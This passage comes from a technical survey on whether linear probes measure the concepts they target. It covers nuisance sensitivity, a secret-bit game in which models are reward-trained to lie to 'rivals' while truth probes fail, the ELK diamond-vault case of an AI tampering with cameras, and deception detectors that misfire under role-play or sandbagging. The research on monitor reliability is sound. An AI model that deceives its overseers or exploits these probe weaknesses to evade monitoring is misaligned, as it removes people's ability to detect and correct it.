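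| Negative sentiment; negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 45 / 60 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment; first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 27 / 49 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

At the high end of the restaurant range, rewriting what a review says about the food moved its "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. The occupation probes show most clearly that accuracy hides such differences, because more than 60 of the 70 had equivalent AUROC while their sensitivity varied by a factor of three to five. For negation, the low end of the range was about the same as for the placebo edits, so some of those probes were close to ideal.

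The restaurant figures are the least certain. Few probes there were equivalent to the best, and the size of the effect depended on whether Klein counted all the edits or only those the filter accepted. Among Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, sensitivity was 0.46–0.89 on the accepted edits and 0.61–1.15 on all of them. The filter probably helped, since human labels confirmed 94% of the accepted restaurant pairs and 83% of all those judged. Elsewhere, the filter made little difference to the results.

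### Where the sensitivity comes from

In Klein's Amazon data, the correlation in a probe's own training texts mattered, rather than an attribute's natural link to sentiment. Negation words occur in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. When either attribute agreed with sentiment in 90% of the training texts, the probe's typical sensitivity was 0.12–0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05–0.06 for negation. Subtracting the effect of the same edits on probes trained without any correlation narrows the gap, giving increases of 0.11–0.16 and 0.09–0.11, perhaps because replacing "not good" with "bad" sharpens the opinion. By either measure, first-person wording affected the score at least as much as negation did.

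When target and nuisance were unrelated in the training texts, the average shifts of near-best probes for occupation and Amazon sentiment were at most 0.08 in either direction. For service and food on Qwen, they still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. For service and food on Qwen, the median probe had an average shift of 0.07, but the average size of its shifts, ignoring direction, was 0.25.

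A simple model shows why balanced training data may not be enough. Suppose that activations have the form

h = T·u + N·v + noise,

where u and v are directions of length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them. T and N are 0 or 1, and they agree in a fraction ρ of the training texts. The average of N is then ρ where T = 1 and 1 − ρ where T = 0, so the difference-of-means direction is w = u + (2ρ − 1)v. Flipping N changes the score by w·v, and flipping T changes it by w·u, which gives

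sensitivity = (c + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c).

If the two directions are perpendicular (c = 0), the sensitivity is 0.8 when ρ is 0.9 and 0 when training is balanced (ρ = 0.5). If the directions overlap with c = 0.7, the sensitivity is still 0.7 after balanced training, because a difference of means along u always picks up the part of v that points the same way.

Klein found such an overlap between service and food, with cosines of 0.65–0.83. The overlap predicted the food sensitivity of difference-of-means probes trained on balanced data, with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression can reduce this sensitivity because it can tilt the probe's direction away from v. With balanced training, the logistic probe that was most accurate on development data had a food sensitivity of 0.13 on Qwen and about 0 on Gemma.

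*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and varied how strongly two of the labels, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training data. The probes' scores tracked the correct labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well above that. Klein's results at 70% agreement, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, mostly fit this pattern. In three of his four settings, near-best probes had sensitivities of at most 0.14. But for service and food on Qwen, their sensitivities reached 0.54, so a correlation below 0.5 isn't safe for every pair of concepts.

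### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Higher accuracy does not reliably indicate lower sensitivity. Among reasonably accurate probes trained on the 90% data, Klein found rank correlations between AUROC and sensitivity ranging from −0.61 (service on Gemma) to +0.38 (occupation on Gemma). The correlation was negative in five of the eight combinations of setting and model, so the more accurate probe was often less sensitive. But someone who picks a probe by accuracy can't know in advance whether this will hold for theirs.

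A better criterion uses examples in which target and nuisance conflict, such as female surgeons and male nurses. Klein computed each probe's AUROC on these examples alone and chose the probe with the highest value. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. He also tried adding 35 "erased" probes to the candidates. Before training one of these, he estimated how activations differ with the nuisance among texts of the same class, then removed those directions. The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen probe, first for Qwen and then for Gemma:

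| Target and nuisance | Chosen by AUROC on all cases | Chosen by AUROC on conflicting cases | Same, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service; food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negative sentiment; negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Negative sentiment; first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

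Ordinary AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.012 for the standard probes and 0.007 for the erased ones. These drops are small, but the output of the "service" probe on Qwen still moved a third of the way to the other class when only the food opinion changed.

Conflicting cases are a useful but incomplete check. The score s₂ = T + 0.5N would pass when N is 0 or 1, because a review that praises only the service scores 1 and one that praises only a dish scores 0.5. Real activations are noisy, so the smaller margin leads to more ranking errors, which is presumably why the check works in practice.

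Klein states several limits. He examined only linear probes on two models of similar size, and only nuisances that he had named beforehand. The two judges often disagreed about which edits to accept. Two other language models that had not made or filtered the edits rated 12–22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as faulty, for instance because the edit changed the strength of the opinion. They rated 2–14% of the first-person wording edits as faulty. The 90% agreement in training was realistic for occupation, since 85% of the surgeons in the original data were men and 91% of the nurses were women. For first-person wording it was an artificial stress test, and few ordinary sentiment datasets would have that flaw.

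### Image probes that never saw the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately trained probes to detect the wrong thing. They worked with ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images without the object that this probe had misclassified as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect these false positives. The training images for the second "horse" probe therefore included no horses, only scenes that the first probe had misclassified as containing one.

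On test images, half of which contained the object, probes trained without the object were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' accuracy above chance. The two directions for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, versus 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms.

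The accuracy result is strong evidence that surroundings and lookalikes can predict an object fairly well. The similarity of the directions is weaker evidence that ordinary probes depend on these cues. The first probe selected the second's training images, so we would expect the two to be somewhat similar even if the first had mostly learned to detect horses. The ordinary accuracy of 81% is also modest, and the experiment doesn't show that a probe could reach 99% without relying on the object.

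Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three measures to supplement accuracy:

- *Hard accuracy* is accuracy on images whose background has been replaced with a random scene that doesn't contain the object. For standard probes, it was 55%, compared with 83% on unaltered images.
- The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive contributions to a probe's score that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 0.16 for standard probes.
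- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the score responds to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image or adding noise. If Δh is the resulting change in activations and w has length 1, it is 1 minus the average of |w·Δh| / ‖Δh‖.

Hard accuracy is the most informative of the three because it is measured on images that place objects outside their usual surroundings. Part of the drop may occur because the network processes a horse pasted into a kitchen less well than a horse in a field. But accuracy fell much less, from 63% to 59%, for probes trained to match the object's outline, so the artificial images can't explain the whole drop. The best method overall reached a hard accuracy of 61%, which is far from reliable.

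Augmentation robustness is hard to interpret by itself, because a probe can be robust by barely responding to anything, including the object. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change and would score about 0.99. Standard probes scored 0.94 for background changes and 0.98 or more for the other types.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

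Psychologists encountered the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They use the term *construct validity* for how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular concept. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that this takes two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same concept. They also asked for discriminant evidence, since defining a concept implies distinguishing it from others. This is the absence of strong agreement with measures of concepts that are supposed to be different.

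A classic failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Scores on its sense-of-humour part correlated at 0.30 with memory for names and faces and at 0.31 with recognising mental states, which were two other parts of the same test. But they correlated at 0.48 with reading comprehension, which belonged to a test of general mental alertness. The first two correlations suggest that the parts measured something in common, but the third suggests that this was mostly general ability and that the test had not established social intelligence as a separate trait.

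Klein's restaurant probes show the same pattern. When an edit reversed the opinion of the service, the scores of all near-best probes moved by 84–119% of the gap between classes, as they should, which is convergent evidence that they measure service. When an edit reversed the opinion of the food, their scores moved by −10% to 89% of the gap, depending on the probe and its training data, so only this second test separated good measures of service from bad ones.

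Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every score reflects both a trait and a method. Two questionnaires may agree because both measure honesty, or because some people tend to tick "yes" whatever the question. They therefore recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Agreement is evidence of validity when the methods are very different, but shows only reliability when they are nearly identical.

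The choice of prompts is part of a probe's method. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being tested, computed as the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and ordinary ones. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and used all 36 pairings with the same tasks. The directions were almost perfectly reliable, in that two from the same pair of prompts, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. But directions from different pairs agreed poorly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.37, even though they were meant to measure the same thing.

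The choice of wording also affected what researchers would conclude about model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given wording was similar on separate halves of the scoring examples, and two other model families also produced trends in both directions. Most of the test prompts were multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary prompts were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A high AUROC on these examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is related to being tested.

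Deception probes need their own discriminant test, because deceptive statements are usually false and a probe might respond to falsehood alone. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two existing deception probes on texts that contain false or deceptive sentences but in which the model isn't trying to deceive. In these texts, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allowed only wrong answers, reciting an actor's line or translating someone else's lie. The probes often classified the texts as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues chose difficult texts, so the results don't show how many false alarms the probes would raise in ordinary use. But they are evidence against treating the probes' scores as a measure of intent to deceive.

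### Why passing these tests is not enough

If a probe's score measures only the target concept, then changing something else, such as food or gender, while the target stays fixed must leave the score unchanged, apart from noise. A probe has to pass this test to count as *measuring* the concept. A probe that fails can still predict labels on more data of the same kind, where a stable correlation with food or gender may even help.

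Passing the discriminant tests is not sufficient, because a constant score passes all of them and fails only the convergent tests. A probe therefore needs to pass both kinds, but even then it may respond to something nobody thought to test. For example, the score T + 0.5M, where M is the length of the review, changes correctly with the service and stays fixed when only the food opinion changes, but it also changes with length. Testing each additional nuisance rules out one such alternative, but there is no complete list of nuisances.

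The tests are also weak evidence of what the network has learned. In a simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear probe could recover the two underlying variables almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights.

Some nuisances are also hard to change without changing the rest of a comment's meaning. Klein tried to test toxicity probes by swapping the group that a comment mentions, such as replacing "gay" with "straight". His judges accepted only 13% of these swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because changing the group changed the claim. For example, "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" means something different if the couple is straight.

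Editing a text also changes only what the text expresses. If someone rewrites "the waiter was slow" as "the waiter was quick", the customer's experience stays the same. Such edits can help show that a probe measures the opinion expressed in a review, but not that it measures what the writer thought. Showing that would require reviews whose writers didn't mean what they wrote, and an independent record of their opinions.

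## What happens when two concepts agree on every training example?

Jayabahu calls it *perfect aliasing* when a nuisance agrees with the target in every one of a probe's training texts. The labels then give no evidence about which of the two they stand for, whereas disagreement in 10% of the texts would give some. Perfect aliasing arises easily with truth probes, because researchers often train them on situations in which a model is supposed to tell the truth, where "the true answer" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" are always the same. The two differ when a model is supposed to lie, which is when people most need the probe to work.

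### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu studied the problem in a game that can separate the two concepts. On each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. A model that plays well tells an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and the model has to reply with a letter. The letters' meanings change from trial to trial.

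Suppose the bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1. Two matched trials then differ only in whether the user claims to be an ally or a rival:

| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter is the alphabetically earlier (0) or later (1) of the two | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
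| Actual answer | The value the model reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The truth and the prescribed answer agree on every ally trial and disagree on every rival trial. The actual answer differs from the prescribed one only when the model makes a mistake.

### Why the two probes are one probe

Suppose a researcher trains one probe to predict the truth and another to predict the prescribed answer, both on ally trials only.

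1. On every ally trial, the two labels are equal.
2. Training chooses w and b to minimise a loss that depends only on the activations and the labels. Both are the same for the two probes, so the researcher minimises the same function twice.
3. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution. The two probes therefore have the same w and b, and they give the same score to every input, including rival trials.
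4. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 1 minus the truth, so the positive and negative cases swap places. Every pair of trials that counts towards one AUROC counts against the other, and a tie adds one half to both, which gives

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

For example, suppose the probe scores two rival trials with bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.9, and two with bit 0 at 0.5 and 1.5. There are four ways to pair a bit-1 trial with a bit-0 trial, and the bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of them (0.9 against 0.5). So the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

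This result follows from the labels alone, so it holds whatever the network computes. Jayabahu confirmed it to within rounding error at 751 combinations of model configuration and layer, but this only checks that the software works correctly.

An AUROC near 0 on rival trials is therefore no evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth. A probe that scores 0.006 for truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and reversing its sign would rank the trials by truth almost perfectly. More ally trials can't settle which concept the probe measures, because both interpretations predict the same accuracy on them. (Causal models that agree on every tested intervention pose a parallel problem.)

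### Results on rival trials

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost points for deceiving an ally or telling a rival the truth. After training, it answered every rival falsely and at least 99.8% of allies truthfully. The probes used the activation just before the answer. At the final layer, the truth probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A truth probe trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs, so the true bit was still linearly decodable.

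Several other models showed the same contrast, but two did not:

| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Truth probe trained on ally trials | Truth probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
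| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give every rival the same value, 1 for Llama and 0 for Mistral, so about half their answers to rivals were false by chance. A probe that detected only the prescribed answer would score 0 on these models. A probe that detected only the model's own answer would score about 0.5, because that answer never changes. The actual scores of 0.815 and 0.969 are closer to what we would expect from a truth probe.

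Training on ally trials thus produced a probe that was close to a truth probe in some models and close to its reverse in others. The two versions of Llama started from the same weights and differed only in the step and batch sizes used in training. Both answered every ally truthfully, so their behaviour towards allies did not reveal the difference.

The probe's ranking also depends on the layer. In the three reward-trained Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42 and reversed the ranking only in later layers. In one run, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.000 from layer 29 onwards.

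At Gemma's final layer, the directions of the ally-trained probe and the probe trained on both kinds of trial had a cosine similarity of 0.53. It would have been −1 if the second probe were simply the first with its sign reversed. The second probe also couldn't work by adding up the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role can match the truth in both cases.

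### Refitted and frozen probes

Aliasing can also make a change of prompt look like a change in what the model represents. Jayabahu tested 15 instructions for dealing with rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing its weights. He trained a truth probe on ally trials under one instruction. For each of the other 14, he tested both the original probe, kept frozen, and a new probe trained on that instruction's ally trials.

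On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For the instruction with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. A researcher who had used only the refitted probe would probably have concluded that this instruction made the model hide the truth.

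Refitting a probe is sometimes better than keeping it frozen. Jayabahu trained a direction on trials that state the bit, then applied it to trials in which the model has to infer the bit. On a reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new trials reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results.

### What the game does not settle

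The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, and the ally-trained probe had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers of examples. Extra ally trials could not have made the two labels disagree, but they might have changed the fitted direction. The results therefore show that the bit can be decoded, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

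A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may only be reading a copy of that number. Such a probe would be of little use to someone who wants to know what a model has worked out for itself. To test this, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with a comparison. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe wasn't reading a copied number.

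However, this check did not reproduce the main result. The instructed Gemma lied to rivals in only 54.5% of trials and gave allies the right answer in 73.3%. Its ally-trained probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551, far from the near-zero scores in the main experiment. Reinforcement learning also failed in three attempts to teach a model to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit.

### When nobody can label the conflicting cases

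Training on rival trials requires someone to know the truth when the model lies. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which nobody does. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video people would like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

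The AI's internal state must reflect the tampering, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a *reporter*, a further output trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can provide reliable labels only for situations they understand. At least two reporters would fit those labels perfectly:

- The *direct translator* converts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms.
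- The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

The two give the same answers throughout the training set, so they have the same loss. They disagree when a plan fools the people watching. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator even has a lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

In the secret-bit game, a researcher can break the tie by adding rival trials. Here, nobody can supply the missing labels, so a solution has to favour the direct translator in some other way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend strongly on the AI's internal state. A human simulator could meet this standard by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. If simulating a person is much simpler and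 faster than translating, adding this step doesn't change that. The counterexample shows that the proposal can fail, but it may still work in a typical network.

### Truth probes without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth by its logical structure instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the respective answers are true. Training minimises the average of

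[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to both, which would also make the first term zero.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues gave one model a prompt full of wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

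They hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions does. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

- the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and
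- the second term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.

Letter-counting and truth therefore both have a perfect loss. If the method finds truth, something other than the loss must be responsible, such as how prominent truth is in the activations. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every property with a perfect loss, or that training will find it.

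Farquhar and colleagues then showed that other properties can be more prominent. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of them separated the two words perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment. Those prompts also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, a stronger distraction than most real texts would contain. But when a subtler prompt described only Alice's general attitude, almost half the probes still learned her opinion on questions where that attitude mattered.

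*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which modifies the method, similarly argues that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

### Lying and being told to lie

Many deception probes do use labels, but the labels record what a model was told to do. Researchers instruct the model to be honest in half the examples and deceptive in the other half, then train a probe to tell the two apart. People would like the probe to detect whether the model lied. If the two instructions are equally common and the deceptive one calls for a lie, Jayabahu shows that "told to deceive" and "lied" agree in a fraction

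γ = ½ [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases, where d₁ is the model's rate of lying under the honest instruction and d₂ its rate under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B never lied under the first and always did under the second, so γ was 1 and the labels were perfectly aliased. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% and 68.8% of cases, for a γ of 0.785.

The formula also shows how many trials a test would need. To expect 25 cases in which the labels disagree, one needs 25/(1 − γ) trials, or 500 if γ is 0.95 and 2,500 if it is 0.99. The more reliably the model follows both instructions, the more trials are needed to find out what the probe measures, and if γ is 1, no number is enough.

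Jayabahu ran such a test on Gemma-2-9B, using five wordings of the instructions and leaving one out of training each time. Only two of the left-out wordings produced enough obedient and disobedient answers to compare. At the final layer, the probes' AUROCs for whether the model had actually lied were 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other, so the direction of the relationship depended on the wording.

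### Lie detectors and role-play

Alice's opinion raised the possibility that a probe measures what a character believes rather than what is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this on probes trained with labels. They collected 8,916 responses to 1,486 questions from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get it wrong, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from *Harry Potter*. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the character.

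These responses have an aliasing problem too. Every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. In a second test, therefore, von Klinski and colleagues placed both a true and a false answer after the same character prompt. For example, the flat-earther says once that the Earth is flat and once that it is round.

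In this shared-prompt test, the true answer is also the one that the model is less likely to give and the one that disobeys the instruction to play the character. Three further datasets examine such competing concepts separately. In each, the true answer is always on the wrong side of the competing concept:

- *Likelihood:* The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with many examples. After these, the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.
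- *Persona belief:* The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that her reply may or may not agree with this belief.
- *Instruction compliance:* The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and an incorrect one in square brackets.

The table gives the AUROCs on Llama for eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and for the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose. True answers are the positive cases throughout.

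| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
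| Stories with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
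| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine rows for earlier probes score well when each answer follows its own prompt, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, but two of those six fall below chance when the answers share a prompt. Almost all the earlier probes did badly on compliance, where they rated a wrong sum in the required brackets as more truthful than a correct sum in the wrong brackets. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance, but it was completely inverted on persona belief and mostly inverted on the separate-prompt test, so it isn't a usable truth probe either.

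Which competing concept a probe picks up also depends on the model. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama but 0.989 in Gemma 3. Passing the three tests in one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

### A probe trained on conflicting examples

The new probe uses the same remedy as mixing ally and rival trials. Von Klinski and colleagues started with true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements. They then added *forced-opposite* questions. In one, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both possible replies, and "Yes" is labelled "honest" even though it is disobedient and far less likely. As a result, truth no longer coincides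 with obedience or likelihood across the training set.

The perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, since the training data were designed to separate truth from these concepts. The shared-prompt score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters of this kind. The probe also has an AUROC of 0.978 when both answers follow the assistant prompt, where truth and obedience go together, so it hasn't simply learned to favour disobedience.

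The shared-prompt AUROC also rose, from 0.607 to 0.898, when the plain-text probe read the activation at the marker that closes the model's turn instead of at the last word of a statement. With a chat format it was 0.885, and the forced-opposite questions then raised it to 0.975, even without the examples about chemical elements. On compliance, nearly all the improvement came from the forced-opposite questions, which raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

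The new probe works less well for some characters. Its average AUROC was at least 0.900 in all three models, but its score for the wizard in Gemma 3 was 0.693 with a shared prompt. There are probably other competing concepts that nobody has identified. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 on the shared-prompt test, so likelihood, persona belief and compliance can't fully explain the low score.

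### Whose beliefs make a statement a lie?

A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so whether a model lies when it plays a flat-earther depends on whether the speaker is the character or the default assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the default assistant. They define its belief as what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They count any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if it fits the character, because a false answer can mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a role.

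Other definitions would assign different labels to the same responses:

| A lie is a statement that… | Flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Flat-earther says the Earth is round |
|---|---|---|
| contradicts the assistant's default belief | Lie | Not a lie |
| contradicts the character's belief | Not a lie | Lie |
| someone makes in order to mislead the user | Not a lie, if the user asked for role-play | Not a lie |

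The character's definition reverses the labels in the shared-prompt test, so each AUROC becomes 1 minus its old value. The "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4 rises from 0.171 to 0.829, and the new probe in Llama falls from 0.976 to 0.024. The "Did you lie?" probe may therefore be a fair measure of lying as the character defines it, though a poor one under the original definition. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is flat would naturally deny lying. In the separate-prompt test, no response would be a lie under the character's definition, so the AUROC would be undefined.

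The default-belief definition suits a monitor meant to flag false content, but not one meant to detect an intention to deceive, because it classifies an actor's false lines as lies. Gupta and colleagues treated alarms of this kind as errors.

The dataset also leaves one pair of concepts indistinguishable. von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the assistant's default belief was wrong, so "contradicts the default belief" and "is false" apply to the same responses. A probe for either would get the same score. Telling them apart would require questions on which the assistant is consistently mistaken, so that an honest answer would be false without contradicting the default belief.

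### Is deception one concept?

Even if researchers agree on a definition, white lies, bluffs and forged evidence may not share a single direction in activation space. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as "make up fake sources" against "only cite sources that exist". They compared the resulting probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma-2-9B:

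| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The larger gain is partly a selection effect, because the best of 16 noisy scores on a dataset tends to be too high. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

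It is less clear whether a probe detects the type it is named after. On synthetic examples of each type, the matching probe ranked among the top three type-specific probes for only 8 of the 16 types, compared with the three expected by chance. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores, so those six may detect much the same thing. This evidence doesn't fit a single concept of deception or 16 separate ones.

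One of their examples connects this result with the compliance problem. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, even by omitting information. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may react to truthful statements that break with a role. That could help explain its AUROC of 0.374 on a dataset where models are pressured to lie about well-known facts, but they did not test the explanation directly.

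Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer evidence that different kinds of deception have more in common than the usual probes reveal. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and applied it to three other datasets. Its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The information needed to do better was present in the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Probes restricted to these directions but trained on the other datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

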